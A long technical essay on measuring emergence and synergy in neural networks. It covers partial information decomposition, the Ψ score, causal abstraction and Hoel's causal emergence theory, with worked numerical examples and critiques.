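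Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token to a few "expert" blocks. They switched off the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations at each step, and the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss across 23 models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

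These findings make neurons a more defensible choice of unit, but none of the studies measured synergy. Even a complete and accurate list of each neuron's individual function would miss a joint code, just as describing each input to XOR separately misses how they jointly determine the output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that individual neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but combining many weak signals could explain that gap without any synergy. If 286,000 neurons matter on every token, there could be many joint codes among neurons with clear individual functions, and finding them would require a direct search.

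### A whole-network variable chosen too freely

The network's output is the safest whole-network variable, because the network determines it, not the researcher. Tolle and colleagues use a reservoir computer's forecast this way. A weakness is that training pushes the output towards the right answer, so a good network's output will usually carry more information about the answer than any one unit does. Ordinary pooling of the units' information is enough to produce this difference.

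An average is also easy to fix in advance. It makes more sense for a flock, where all the birds' positions share a scale, than for neurons. In a ReLU network, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights doesn't change the network's output for any input, but it does change the average over neurons. An average also doesn't show which of two neurons is high and which is low.

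The remaining option is to search for a variable, but the search may find one that counts as emergent without reflecting any interaction between units. For example, two neurons that never interact could each hold a random bit, with a 99% chance of keeping it from one step to the next. The XOR of the two bits then persists 98% of the time, so its present value provides about 0.86 bits of information about its next value. Neither neuron's bit alone provides any information about the XOR's next value. By the definition of Rosas and colleagues, this XOR is causally emergent, even though the system consists of two separate memories. A search over all possible functions would find it, but few people would call it a collective computation.

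Work on causal abstraction has examined the same danger in detail. Geiger, Harding and Icard explain the idea in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), and Geiger and others gave a fuller mathematical treatment in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* that year. On this view, a network implements an algorithm if some map links the network's states to the algorithm's variables so that interventions on the two have matching effects. One example from Geiger, Harding and Icard is a task with two pairs of objects, where the answer is yes if both pairs match or neither does. The natural algorithm checks each pair, then compares the two results.

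In a small hand-built network, one hidden unit is active when the first object's value exceeds the second's, and another is active in the reverse case. The algorithm's variable "the first pair matches" corresponds to these two units being equal. To test this mapping, a researcher records both units' values on one input, inserts them while the network runs on another, and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. In networks trained on the task, no grouping of neurons matched the algorithm, but groups of rotated coordinates did.

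If a rotation is allowed, it is hard to justify ruling out more complicated maps. Sutter and colleagues proved that, with no restrictions on the map, any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves it, under some fairly mild conditions. The possible inputs must be countable, every layer must preserve all the information about the input, every output must be reachable from every layer, and the network must have room for the algorithm's steps in the right order. The second condition helps explain the result. If a hidden state still contains the whole input, a sufficiently complicated map can recover the input, compute what the algorithm would do, and select a hidden state that produces the required output.

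The experiments went further than the theorem, because they also used networks that couldn't do the task. Sutter and colleagues trained maps of increasing complexity and measured how often the network's output after an intervention matched the algorithm's. On the two-pairs task, the most complex maps scored over 80% on networks with random weights. They then tested language models on sentences of the Mary-and-John kind, using an algorithm whose one intermediate step is to note the order of the names. Only the two larger of the four model sizes learned this task, but complex maps reached 100% on untrained models of every size. As training went on, simpler maps became good enough, which may be more informative than the final scores.

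A whole-network variable is also a map from the network's state to something simpler, so it has the same problem. If an untrained network receives two random bits, its hidden state will usually preserve both somehow, and a flexible enough function of that state can return their XOR. The function computes the XOR, not the network, but a researcher who compared this variable with the single neurons might well report emergence. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025), many interpretability methods, including causal ones, produce plausible explanations of untrained networks. Running the same search on an untrained copy of the network is an easy precaution.

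One response is to allow only simple maps, such as linear ones. Sutter and colleagues object that there is no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow, and that requiring linear maps assumes an answer to how networks encode information. Geiger and colleagues reply that an explanation should predict what a network does on inputs that weren't used to find the explanation. The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. A map that amounts to a lookup table is unlikely to work on new inputs. Prediction on new inputs seems a better criterion than simplicity because it doesn't require a view on linearity and it applies directly to whole-network variables. Researchers can find the variable using some inputs and then test it on others, preferably of a different kind.

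### Learning the variable from the score

McSharry, Kaplanis and colleagues automate the search in *Learning diverse causally emergent representations from time series data* (NeurIPS 2024). One neural network computes a candidate variable from the system's state. Other networks estimate how well the variable predicts its own next value, and how well each unit predicts that same value. Training adjusts the candidate to maximise Ψ, the variable's information about its own future minus the units' separate information about that future.

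McSharry and colleagues first tried this on strings of bits with a known answer. The parity of all the bits except the last stayed the same from one step to the next with 99% probability, and so did the last bit. The parity is the emergent variable, with a true score of about 0.92 bits. The method found the parity and estimated its score accurately. When they rewarded only prediction, without the penalty for what the units predict, the network learned the last bit instead.

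They then trained a second variable to be independent of the first, and it turned out to be the XOR of the parity and the last bit, which nobody had designed. This XOR is a true feature of the data, so finding it is evidence in the method's favor. But such variables arise easily, because any two independent quantities that persist have an XOR that also persists. The two separate memories above have one for the same reason.

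The method risks circularity because the same score is used to select the variable and to judge whether it is emergent. McSharry and colleagues address part of this problem. During training, the candidate network can cause the estimators to underestimate what the units predict, which inflates the score. After training, they therefore freeze the variable, retrain the estimators and compute a version of Ψ corrected for redundancy. This guards against estimation errors, but it doesn't show that the variable means anything apart from its score, because the check is another score of the same type.

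The bit strings avoid this circularity because the right answer is known independently. Simulations of the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, partly avoid it. The learned variable identified which of four shapes a moving pattern was in 53% of the time, against 25% for guessing and 35% for a variable trained only to predict. Recordings of brain activity offer no such check. The original design consistently found no emergence in electrical recordings from a monkey. McSharry and colleagues then switched to a design that starts with more information about the system, partly because earlier work using the same theory had reported emergence in that dataset, and the new design found it. The switch may have been sensible, but the result can't count as independent confirmation.

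### The target and the time lag

For a network with a task, the correct answer is the obvious target. It ties the measurement to what the network is supposed to do, which may differ from what it does. The result then depends on the mix of inputs as well as on the network. For example, if each input to XOR is independently 1 with a probability of 90% instead of 50%, each input alone carries about 0.21 of the output's 0.68 bits of entropy, instead of none. A network tested on unbalanced data can therefore look less synergistic without any change to its weights.

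The network's own next state is the usual target when there is no correct answer, or when the question is about dynamics. It covers everything the network does, including activity with no bearing on the task. "Next" means the next time step in a recurrent network, but it needs defining in a transformer, where it could mean the next layer or the next token and the choice changes what is being tested. The. choice of which part of the next state to predict also matters, because in the two-bit parity example the parity is predictable but the individual bits are not.

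McSharry and colleagues predict one step ahead but note that any later step is valid in principle. This choice can change the result, even in a deterministic system of two units. At each step, unit 1 becomes the XOR of the two units, and unit 2 copies unit 1's previous state. If the starting bits are random and the target is unit 1's state one step later, the information is purely synergistic. Two steps later, unit 1 always equals unit 2's starting value, and three steps later it equals its own, so at either lag a single unit's starting value determines the target. A researcher who tried all three lags and reported only one could therefore present the system as emergent or as not emergent.

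## Compute what the whole predicts beyond its units

Once a researcher has chosen the units, the target and the time lag, the simplest calculation is to add up the information each unit carries about the target separately and subtract that sum from the information they carry together. The difference is hard to interpret because synergistic information raises it and redundant information lowers it. Williams and Beer's partial information decomposition (PID) is meant to separate the two.

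Take two units and a target Y. Write I(1; Y) for the mutual information between unit 1 and Y, I(2; Y) for unit 2's, and I(1,2; Y) for what the pair carries together. PID assumes that redundant (R), unique (U₁ and U₂) and synergistic (S) information add up like this:

- I(1,2; Y) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S
- I(1; Y) = R + U₁
- I(2; Y) = R + U₂

A researcher can compute the three quantities on the left from data, but the right side has four unknowns. Subtracting the last two equations from the first gives S − R = I(1,2; Y) − I(1; Y) − I(2; Y), the same simple calculation as before. The data therefore determine the difference between synergy and redundancy, but not the size of either. To find each one, the researcher has to add a fourth equation, usually a rule for how much information counts as redundant.

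### One gate, two answers

An AND gate shows how much the rule matters. It outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. If the inputs are two fair coin flips, this happens a quarter of the time, so the output has 0.811 bits of uncertainty. Knowing both inputs removes all of it. Knowing one input leaves no uncertainty if that input is 0, because the output must be 0, and 1 bit if it is 1, because the output then equals the other input. On average 0.5 bits remain, so each input carries 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits about the output. Synergy therefore exceeds redundancy by 0.811 − 0.311 − 0.311 = 0.189 bits under any rule that obeys the equations.

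Redundancy can't exceed the information that either input provides alone. If no term can be negative, redundancy is between 0 and 0.311 bits, and synergy is between 0.189 and 0.5 bits.

The minimum mutual information rule (MMI), which Proca and colleagues used to score neurons, sets redundancy equal to the information in the less informative source. Here both inputs carry 0.311 bits, so redundancy is 0.311 bits, neither input has unique information, and synergy is 0.5 bits. MMI always gives redundancy the largest value the equations allow without negative terms. Because the data fix the difference between synergy and redundancy, MMI also gives synergy its largest allowed value.

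MMI became popular partly because it is easy to compute. Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, also note that it agrees with three other rules when two sources and a single target all follow bell curves. They object that it compares how much information the sources carry without checking whether they carry the same information.

*An operational information decomposition via synergistic disclosure* (Rosas, Mediano and colleagues, 2020) starts from synergy instead. It defines synergy as the most information about the output that a message based on both inputs can carry without revealing anything about either input on its own. For two fair, independent bits, the best message is always their XOR. If the inputs to AND differ, the output must be 0, and if they match, it is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Knowing the XOR therefore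 reduces the average uncertainty about the output from 0.811 bits to 0.5, which gives 0.311 bits of synergy.

| Rule | Redundant | Unique to each input | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy set to zero | 0 | 0.311 | 0.189 |
| MMI | 0.311 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Synergistic disclosure | 0.5 | 0 | 0.311 |

The last row does not satisfy the equations above. It lists 0.5 bits of redundancy, although neither input alone carries more than 0.311 bits. Rosas and colleagues say that this term corresponds only loosely to redundancy in the usual sense. MMI measures how much information the pair adds to that of its more informative member, while disclosure measures how much someone could reveal while keeping each member private. Both give 1 bit of synergy for XOR, so XOR is a poor example for choosing between them.

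Rosas and colleagues computed synergy for randomly drawn distributions using disclosure and four older rules. Results from every pair of the older rules had correlations above 0.94. Disclosure correlated with the others at around 0.70 and usually gave lower values. These correlations suggest that the choice of rule may matter less when the goal is only to compare systems, but the study did not include MMI, and random distributions may not resemble those in a trained network.

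### Why nobody has settled on a rule

Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches to PID and report no consensus on which is best. This is partly because several properties that each look reasonable can't all hold at once.

Much of the argument concerns the two-bit copy, in which the sources are two independent fair bits and the target is both bits. Many people expect no redundancy and no synergy here, because each source provides its own bit. Under MMI, however, 1 bit counts as redundant because each source carries 1 bit about the target, and the synergy must then also be 1 bit. This matters for emergence because two units that each store their own bit form a two-bit copy when the target is their joint next state, so MMI assigns synergy to units that never interact.

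Adding a requirement that independent bits have no redundancy in this case can force a negative term when there are three sources. Suppose the sources are two fair coins and their XOR, and the target is all three bits. Any two of the bits determine the third, so the target is a relabelled copy of any two sources. Every pair of sources is independent, so under the requirement no pair has any redundancy. Each source then has 1 bit that neither of the other two has alone, which makes 3 bits altogether. The target contains only 2 bits, so some other term has to be negative.

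Every rule has to give up at least one requirement. MMI gives up the one about independent bits. Some rules allow negative terms, which their inventors interpret as misinformation about the target. Another proposal lets the answer depend on how the target's states are labelled, which most statisticians would find hard to accept. None of these seems obviously right, so it is better to check a result under two rules that can disagree than to search for the correct one.

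A second problem is that the number of PID terms grows very quickly with the number of units. There are 4 terms for two sources, 18 for three, 166 for four, 7,579 for five and more than 7.8 million for six. With three sources, for example, PID needs a separate term for information that is available from unit 1, and also from units 2 and 3 together, but not from unit 2 or unit 3 alone. Researchers therefore often decompose pairs of units and average the results, which misses anything that needs three units. If the target is the parity of three random bits, no pair has any information about it, so the average synergy over pairs is zero.

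### A theory of emergent variables

In *Reconciling emergences*, Rosas and colleagues group most of these terms together instead of handling each one separately. They compute a whole-network variable V from the units' state and treat it as one more source alongside the units, with the system's future as the target. V is causally emergent if it has unique information about that future, meaning information that no unit has by itself.

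They generalise this with a number k, the order of emergence. V is emergent of order k if it has information about the future that no group of k or fewer units has. Suppose the parity of ten random bits tends to persist. Any nine of the bits give no information about the parity, so the parity is emergent of order 9. Emergence of a high order implies emergence of every lower order, but not the reverse.

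Rosas and colleagues then prove that a system has some emergent variable of order k exactly when its units have synergistic information of that order about the system's future. They call the amount of this synergy the system's emergence capacity. A researcher can therefore ask whether a system could have emergent variables without proposing one. The theorem doesn't guarantee a simple or meaningful variable, however. If the synergy exists, the complete state of all the units qualifies as V, and Rosas and colleagues acknowledge in the preprint's appendix that this may be a poor way to represent the emergence. Computing the synergy also still requires a redundancy rule.

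The theory distinguishes two kinds of emergence by what V predicts. In downward causation, V predicts the future of a particular unit (or a group of k units) better than the units do separately. The paper's example is a system in which the present parity of all the units sets the next value of unit 1, while the other units take 0 or 1 at random. In causal decoupling, V predicts its own future through information that no single unit contains at either time. An example is the parity that persists while every individual bit stays unpredictable.

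These names imply more than the definitions require. Anyone could build the first example by connecting all the units to an XOR gate and sending its output back to unit 1. The parity would then predict unit 1 because the gate computes it and the wires carry it there. Separating the two kinds requires decomposing the future as well as the present. Mediano and colleagues describe an extension called integrated information decomposition, or ΦID, which pairs each of PID's four terms with four ways the future can hold the information, giving 16 terms for two units.

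"Causal" is also used here in a limited sense, associated with the economist Clive Granger, in which one thing causes another if knowing its past improves predictions of the other's future. Intervening on an artificial network is feasible and would support a stronger reading, but most applications of this theory observe a system without intervening.

### Deriving Ψ

Computing unique information directly requires the joint probabilities of all the units, which nobody can estimate for a large network. Rosas and colleagues offer a cheaper score:

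Ψ = I(V now; V next) − [I(unit 1 now; V next) + … + I(unit n now; V next)]

Each term compares V with itself or with a single unit, so a network with 10,000 units needs 10,001 estimates of mutual information. In the two-bit parity example, with the parity as V, Ψ = 0.53 − 0 − 0 = 0.53.

A positive Ψ is enough to show emergence, by an argument in three steps:

1. V is computed from the units, so it can't tell us more about V's next value than all the units together can. Replacing V now with the full set of units therefore leaves Ψ the same or raises it.
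2. The sum in brackets counts everything that any single unit carries about V's next value at least once. What remains after subtracting it can't exceed the synergy among the units.
3. V's next value is computed from the units' next state, so synergy about the former can't exceed synergy about the latter.

Ψ is therefore at most the synergy the units have about their own future. If Ψ is positive, so is the synergy, and by the earlier theorem the system has an emergent variable. The proof in the preprint's appendix stops there, although it is meant to establish a result about V itself. The same counting completes the proof, because V has more information about its next value than the sum of the units' separate contributions, so it must have some information that no single unit has.

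Rosas and colleagues say that the result holds for any PID that meets certain conditions. MMI meets them, but synergistic disclosure does not because it breaks step 2. Suppose two units are never on together, and runs start equally often with both off, only the first on, or only the second on. If both are off, they stay off, and if one is on, a coin flip decides which one is on next. Let V be whether any unit is on. V provides 0.918 bits about its own next value and each unit provides 0.252, so Ψ is about 0.415. MMI gives 0.667 bits of synergy. Disclosure gives zero, because any message that changes the odds of the three states also changes the odds that a particular unit is on. So whether there is any synergy can depend on the choice of PID, even when Ψ is clearly positive.

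A Ψ of zero is inconclusive. In the downward causation example, the present parity V completely determines unit 1's next value, so the parity is emergent. But the other units' next values are coin flips, which makes the next parity random. Neither V nor any single unit predicts it, so Ψ = 0. Rosas and colleagues have a companion score for such cases, Δ, which uses a single unit's future as the target and is 1 bit here.

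Negative values are inconclusive too. Ψ subtracts shared information once for every unit that has it, so a system in which many units carry the same information can score far below zero and still contain synergy. The order-k version makes this worse because it subtracts the information in every group of k units. For the attention heads of GPT-2-small, the order-2 version subtracts a term for every pair of heads, and each head appears in 143 pairs. Ψ may also be negative because the researcher picked the wrong V.

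A positive value can also mislead if V depends on something outside the measured units. Rosas and colleagues point out that even an unrelated series of numbers satisfies Ψ > 0 if its current values predict its later ones. When they analysed recordings from 64 electrodes on a macaque's brain during a reaching task, they couldn't use the position of the monkey's wrist as V, because it probably depended on brain activity that the electrodes missed. Instead, they used the position that a statistical model predicted from the recordings, and found a positive Ψ for lags of up to about 0.2 seconds. The same problem arises if V is a network's output but only some of its neurons are recorded, since the output also depends on the others.

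### Should "emergent" mean synergistic?

In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas (2026) argue for using the vocabulary of partial information decomposition (PID) throughout AI research. They note that people use "synergy" for interactions between attention heads, for teams of AI agents that beat single agents, and for humans who do better with AI than without it. They propose calling a system's behaviour emergent only if it carries synergistic information about task-relevant outcomes.

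The proposal usefully excludes groups that do well merely by pooling independent hints, and it doesn't depend on whether an ability appears suddenly as models grow. Requiring relevance to the task also excludes much, but not all, of the synergy that a network never uses.

They give three tests. The first measures emergence capacity by computing the synergy that each pair of units has about the pair's joint future, commonly taking the median over pairs. It needs no whole-network variable but detects only synergy between two units. The second uses the definition from *Reconciling emergences* and checks whether V has unique information about the system's future. They consider this test the most rigorous and the hardest to compute. The third is Ψ.

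The tests don't fully match the proposal. A pair's joint future may have nothing to do with the task, so a system can pass the first test without meeting the criterion. An "only if" condition can rule claims out but can't confirm them, yet Riedl and Rosas treat positive results as confirming emergence. The criterion is falsifiable in principle, as they say, but refuting a claim requires showing that synergy is absent. Ψ can't show this, and the other two tests can do so only under a chosen rule.

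Riedl had groups of ten language-model agents each propose a whole number, and the numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents learned only whether the total was too high or too low. Groups passed the first and third tests, with the group's error as V. Groups without special instructions showed strong synergy but little coordination. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success alone, but the combination did. This is evidence against treating synergy as a measure of how well a group works.

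The study used MMI and also checked Williams and Beer's original redundancy rule. Liardi and colleagues fault both rules for comparing amounts of information and not its content. Both give 1 bit of redundancy for the two-bit copy, and therefore 1 bit of synergy, so their agreement can't rule out a false positive from agents that merely repeat their own habits. The study also included a better safeguard, a comparison designed to account for each series' tendency to resemble its own past.

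One of the four objections Riedl and Rosas answer is that ordinary mutual information is enough. They reply that they want to explain what simpler measures capture, not replace them. This is reasonable, but it concedes a lot. PID is easy to accept as a vocabulary, but using it to settle disputes requires an agreed rule, and there isn't one.

Other critics prefer the O-information, a single score for the balance between redundancy and synergy. A score of zero could mean that both are absent or that both are large. The advantage of the balance is that, for two sources, the data determine it without a choice of PID rule. For the AND gate, synergy exceeds redundancy by 0.189 bits under MMI and its competitors alike. If no term may be negative, this surplus proves that some synergy exists. It makes sense to report the balance first and then say what a particular rule adds.

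Other established methods, including causal abstraction, also study joint effects. Riedl and Rosas reply that none of these methods distinguishes redundant, unique and synergistic information about a target. They are right, and they accept that PID describes behaviour and that claims about mechanism need other support, such as ablation. For someone who wants to know how a network works, causal abstraction is more useful than PID.

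The last objection is that attention heads, teams of agents and people working with AI are different phenomena. Riedl and Rosas answer that these systems may organise information in similar ways despite their different mechanisms, and that the resulting predictions can be tested against evidence. That is reasonable as a research plan, but their own treatment of people working with AI shows how easily the analogy can fail. They argue that on questions the AI could not answer alone, its separate information about the outcome is close to zero, and they treat people's remaining improvement as mostly synergy.

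But better performance is not the same as mutual information. If the AI's solo result is "wrong" on every one of these questions, it never varies, so it can contribute neither unique information nor synergy. The source would have to be something that varies, such as what the AI writes during the conversation, and then there is no reason to assume that it carries no information on its own. According to a footnote, the same study also estimated a formal PID and found positive synergy, which supports the claim much better than the argument from improvement does.

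## Consider measures based on interventions or simpler descriptions

Ψ and the synergy measures compare a whole with its units taken one at a time. Another family of measures compares a detailed description of how the system moves between its possible states with a simpler one that groups some of those states together. In Erik Hoel's theory of causal emergence, the simpler description can have stronger causal relations than the detailed one.

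### Effective information

Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi introduced the theory in 2013. It uses a quantity called effective information. To measure it, a researcher sets the system to each of its states with equal probability, runs it for one step, and computes the mutual information between the chosen state and the next one. Because the researcher chooses the states, the result depends only on the probabilities of moving from one state to another, not on which states the system happens to visit. If those probabilities are already known, effective information can be calculated without intervening on the system.

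Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems*, illustrate the theory with four states. From states 1, 2 and 3, the system moves to 1, 2 or 3 with a probability of one third each. Once in state 4, it stays there. The calculation for the detailed description goes like this:

1. If each starting state is equally likely, each next state is equally likely too, so there are 2 bits of uncertainty about the next state.
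2. Starting from state 4 leaves no uncertainty. Starting from any other state leaves three equally likely outcomes, or 1.585 bits. The average is ¾ × 1.585 = 1.189 bits.
3. Effective information is the difference, 2 − 1.189 = 0.811 bits.

The researcher now puts states 1, 2 and 3 in group A and state 4 in group B. To set the system to A, the researcher picks one of its three states at random. A always leads to A and B always leads to B, so the starting group determines the next group. If the researcher sets each group half the time, this simpler description scores 1 bit. In Hoel's theory, the gain of 0.189 bits over the four-state description is the causal emergence.

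The simpler description has more effective information, despite having fewer states, because effective information is the product of a description's size and its effectiveness. Size is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states. Effectiveness is determinism (how reliably each state leads to a particular next state) minus degeneracy (how much different states lead to the same next states). Grouping halves the size here, from 2 to 1, but raises effectiveness from 0.41 to 1.

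*When the map is better than the territory* (Hoel, 2016) extends the example to any number of states, all but one of which change at random into one another. The detailed description scores 0.54 bits with eight states and about 0.01 bits with a thousand, while the two-group description still scores 1 bit.

A grouped description can score higher even when a system has no randomness. Hoel also describes six AND gates wired together so that many of their 64 joint states lead to the same next state. The detailed description scores 2.43 bits out of a possible 6, and a description with eight states scores 3 out of 3. Such cases are the relevant ones for a trained network that runs without randomness, because its determinism is already perfect and grouping can help only by reducing degeneracy. If each of the network's states led to a different next state, no grouping could score higher than the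 detailed description.

### Is the gain real?

Scott Aaronson (2017), in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn't)*, argues that the gain is only a matter of normalisation. Giving equal weight to four states puts the system in group A three-quarters of the time. Giving equal weight to two groups puts it there half the time. The theory therefore compares two descriptions under two different distributions. If both descriptions use the same distribution, the gain in the four-state example disappears:

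| How often the researcher sets each state | Detailed description | Two groups |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the four states equally often | 0.811 bits | 0.811 bits |
| Each of the two groups equally often | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Effective information compares the top left figure with the bottom right one. Within a row, the simpler description can do as well as the detailed one but never better, because the detailed state determines the group.

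Hoel wrote a five-page response, which Aaronson posted while standing by the objection. In his explainer, *a primer on causal emergence*, Hoel attributes the criticism to a misunderstanding of the theory. He later defended separate distributions in *Quantifying emergent complexity* (Hoel, 2026), pointing out that nobody testing whether a switch controls a light bulb would weight the switch's positions by the atoms involved.

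This is a good reason to give "on" and "off" equal weight when the question is about the switch, but it doesn't show that the detailed description lacks anything. Hoel's 2016 paper compares the theory with channel capacity, the most information that a noisy channel can carry under the best choice of inputs, and treats a simpler description as a code that uses this capacity. But the capacity belongs to the detailed system. In the four-state example it is 1 bit, and the detailed description reaches it in the bottom row of the table. Grouping the states is a convenient way to find the right inputs, but Aaronson could accept that.

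In *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns*, Dewhurst (2020) asks whether the measure is really causal or really about emergence, and concludes that it supports only an epistemic kind of causal emergence. That seems right for the four-state example. Thinking in terms of A and B makes the system easier to understand, but the system has no extra causal powers.

Eberhardt and Lee (2022), in *Causal Emergence*, object that the interventions themselves can be seriously ambiguous. Suppose we change the four-state example so that state 3 has a 30% chance of moving to state 4 and otherwise goes to 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability. The grouped description still scores higher, at 0.76 bits against 0.69, but setting the system to A no longer has a definite effect. The chance of reaching state 4 is 30% if we set A by choosing state 3, and zero if we choose state 1 or 2. The 10% chance in the grouped description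 is an average over the three states.

Eberhardt and Lee also show that removing a variable from a model and then grouping states can give a different result from grouping first and then removing the variable. They argue that any account of causes at several scales should avoid both problems. This objection is more practical than Aaronson's, because a researcher who wants to use a simpler description to control a network needs interventions in that description to have predictable effects.

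In *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation*, Comolatti and Hoel (2022) checked a dozen measures from fields including philosophy, psychology and genetics, and found cases under every measure in which grouping strengthened causes. This suggests that causal emergence is not a quirk of effective information, which was the most conservative measure. All the measures depend on sufficiency and necessity, or generalisations of them. Sufficiency is the probability of the effect given the cause, and necessity is 1 minus the probability of the effect when the cause is absent.

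One of these measures, due to the philosopher Ellery Eells, subtracts the probability of the effect without the cause from its probability with the cause. In the original four-state example, state 1 as a cause of state 2 scores ⅓ − 2/9 = 1/9, while A as a cause of A scores 1. So the result isn't specific to effective information. But the dozen measures are built from the same two ingredients, so they don't confirm it independently. The comparison also changes both the cause and the effect, and it is much easier to reliably bring about "somewhere in A" than "state 2".

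### Causal emergence 2.0

Hoel revised the theory because the original version needed equal weighting to detect emergence, and because it picked out a single best scale and ignored the rest. A computer, for example, has circuits, machine code and an operating system, and it would be odd if only one of these mattered.

The revised theory, causal emergence 2.0, drops the size factor and scores each description by its effectiveness alone. With equal weighting, this is effective information as a share of the most that a description with that many states could have. The researcher then groups states step by step and records how much each step raises the score. One such path through the four-state example looks like this:

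| Description | Effective information | Maximum | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four states separate | 0.811 bits | 2 bits | 0.41 | |
| States 1 and 2 grouped | 0.918 bits | 1.585 bits | 0.58 | 0.17 |
| States 1, 2 and 3 grouped | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1.00 | 0.42 |

The gains add up to 0.59, which is the degree of causal emergence. Hoel also introduces emergent complexity, the entropy of the steps' shares of the total gain, which measures how evenly the gains are spread. Here the shares are 29% and 71%, which gives 0.87 bits, compared with 1 bit for an even split.

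The path should end at the description with the highest score, or at the most detailed of these if several tie. Hoel recommends the longest path there through valid descriptions, which are those that behave consistently with the detailed system. But there may be more than one longest path. In the example, a researcher could equally well have grouped states 2 and 3 first.

*Engineering Emergence* (Jansma and Hoel, 2025) avoids this choice by scoring every possible grouping. A grouping's contribution is its score minus the best score among the more detailed descriptions that can be grouped further to produce it. Four states allow fifteen descriptions, including the fully detailed one. Grouping any two of states 1, 2 and 3 contributes 0.17, and grouping all three contributes 1 − 0.58 = 0.42. No other grouping contributes anything, because grouping state 4 with another state makes the description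 less reliable.

Jansma and Hoel found that small systems differ greatly in where these contributions fall. In some, most of the gain comes from the simplest descriptions, and in others from descriptions close to the detailed one. They also designed systems in which only one simpler description contributes. In one such design, the states form separate rings, and the system usually moves to the next state in its ring but occasionally stays where it is. Grouping part of a ring doesn't help, but grouping a whole ring gives a state that always leads back to itself.

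They no longer require descriptions to be consistent with the detailed system, because they found that checking for consistency made little difference to their results. That may be true of their examples, but without the check, the ambiguous interventions that Eberhardt and Lee describe can occur again.

Hoel says that the revised theory can detect emergence even when both descriptions use the same underlying distribution, which looks like an answer to Aaronson. The four-state example supports this claim. If all four states are equally likely, both descriptions carry 0.811 bits. Dividing by the maximum, which is 2 bits for four states and 1 bit for two groups, gives scores of 0.41 and 0.81. But the second score is higher only because the same amount of information is divided by a smaller number.

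The same thing happens in a system with two sets of four states, where each state moves at random within its own set. Effective information is 1 bit whether or not the researcher groups the states, so there is no emergence under the original theory. Grouping them raises the revised score from ⅓ to 1. The two sets are plainly a sensible way to describe the system, and Hoel treats cases like this as a success for the revision for that reason. But the score measures efficiency, and a simpler description can use more of its capacity without containing any information that the detailed one lacks.

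### Variables that predict themselves

Someone who wants to ignore a network's details needs to know whether a simpler description can stand alone. Lionel Barnett and Anil Seth proposed a criterion for this in 2023, called dynamical independence. A whole-network variable V is dynamically independent if the units' past adds nothing to a prediction of V's next value once someone knows V's own past:

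I(units' past; V next | V's past) = 0

The vertical bar means "given". The quantity on the left is the transfer entropy from the units to V. If it is above zero, it is the amount of predictive information missing from V's own history. The group label in the original four-state example passes, because knowing which state within A the system occupies doesn't help predict the next group.

Rosas, Geiger and colleagues proposed a related criterion, computational closure, in *Software in the natural world* (2024). They modeled it on software, which a programmer can follow without knowing the voltages in the computer's circuits. The definition uses causal states, an idea from computational mechanics. Two histories of a system belong to the same causal state if they give the same predictions about its future. The causal states and the transitions between them form the system's ε-machine, which Yuan,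 Zhang and colleagues describe as predicting as well as possible with the least complexity.

V has its own ε-machine, built from V's history alone. V is computationally closed if its machine is a simplified version of the system's machine, so that each causal state of the system corresponds to exactly one causal state of V. Every dynamically independent variable is computationally closed, because the system's causal state determines all predictions about V, and under dynamical independence V's own history gives the same predictions.

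Neither criterion mentions synergy, and a system of three units shows how the verdicts can come apart. At every step, the units update together:

- Unit 3 becomes a new coin flip.
- Unit 2 takes unit 3's previous value.
- Unit 1 becomes the XOR of the previous values of units 1 and 2.

| Variable | Synergy about the units' next state | What its own past reveals about its next value | What the units add |
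|---|---|---|---|
| XOR of units 1 and 2 | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Units 2 and 3 as a pair | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits |

The XOR determines unit 1's next value, which no single unit helps predict, so the XOR is emergent under the synergy definition of Rosas, Mediano and colleagues. But the XOR's next value also depends on unit 3's latest coin flip, and the XOR's past values carry no information about that flip. The XOR is therefore not dynamically independent, and a researcher who tracked only the XOR could not predict its next value at all.

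The pair made up of units 2 and 3 has the opposite result. Unit 1 has no effect on either unit, so the pair is dynamically independent. There is no synergy, because the only predictable part of the pair's future is unit 2's next value, and unit 3 alone is enough to predict it.

The XOR satisfies computational closure, but only trivially. Considered alone, it is a series of fair coin flips, so its machine has only one causal state, and every causal state of the system corresponds to that one. Unit 3 is dynamically independent for a similarly trivial reason, since nothing predicts a new coin flip. Anyone who uses these criteria should therefore first check that the variable's past helps predict its future.

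Hoel objects that criteria like these identify which simpler descriptions are valid but don't measure what a description contributes. If a system has eight states and never leaves the one it starts in, any grouping of the states is valid and none improves on the detailed description. That's true, but a valid description is still useful to someone who wants to predict a large network without tracking every neuron, whether or not it makes the causes stronger.

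Hoel also objects that measures of this kind depend on the data. In a ring of units that copy one another, for example, mutual information depends on how varied the starting states are, even though the copying is always perfect. The objection also applies to dynamical independence in trained networks, where a variable might predict itself well on one set of inputs only because those inputs never vary the details that affect it.

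### Effective information in artificial networks

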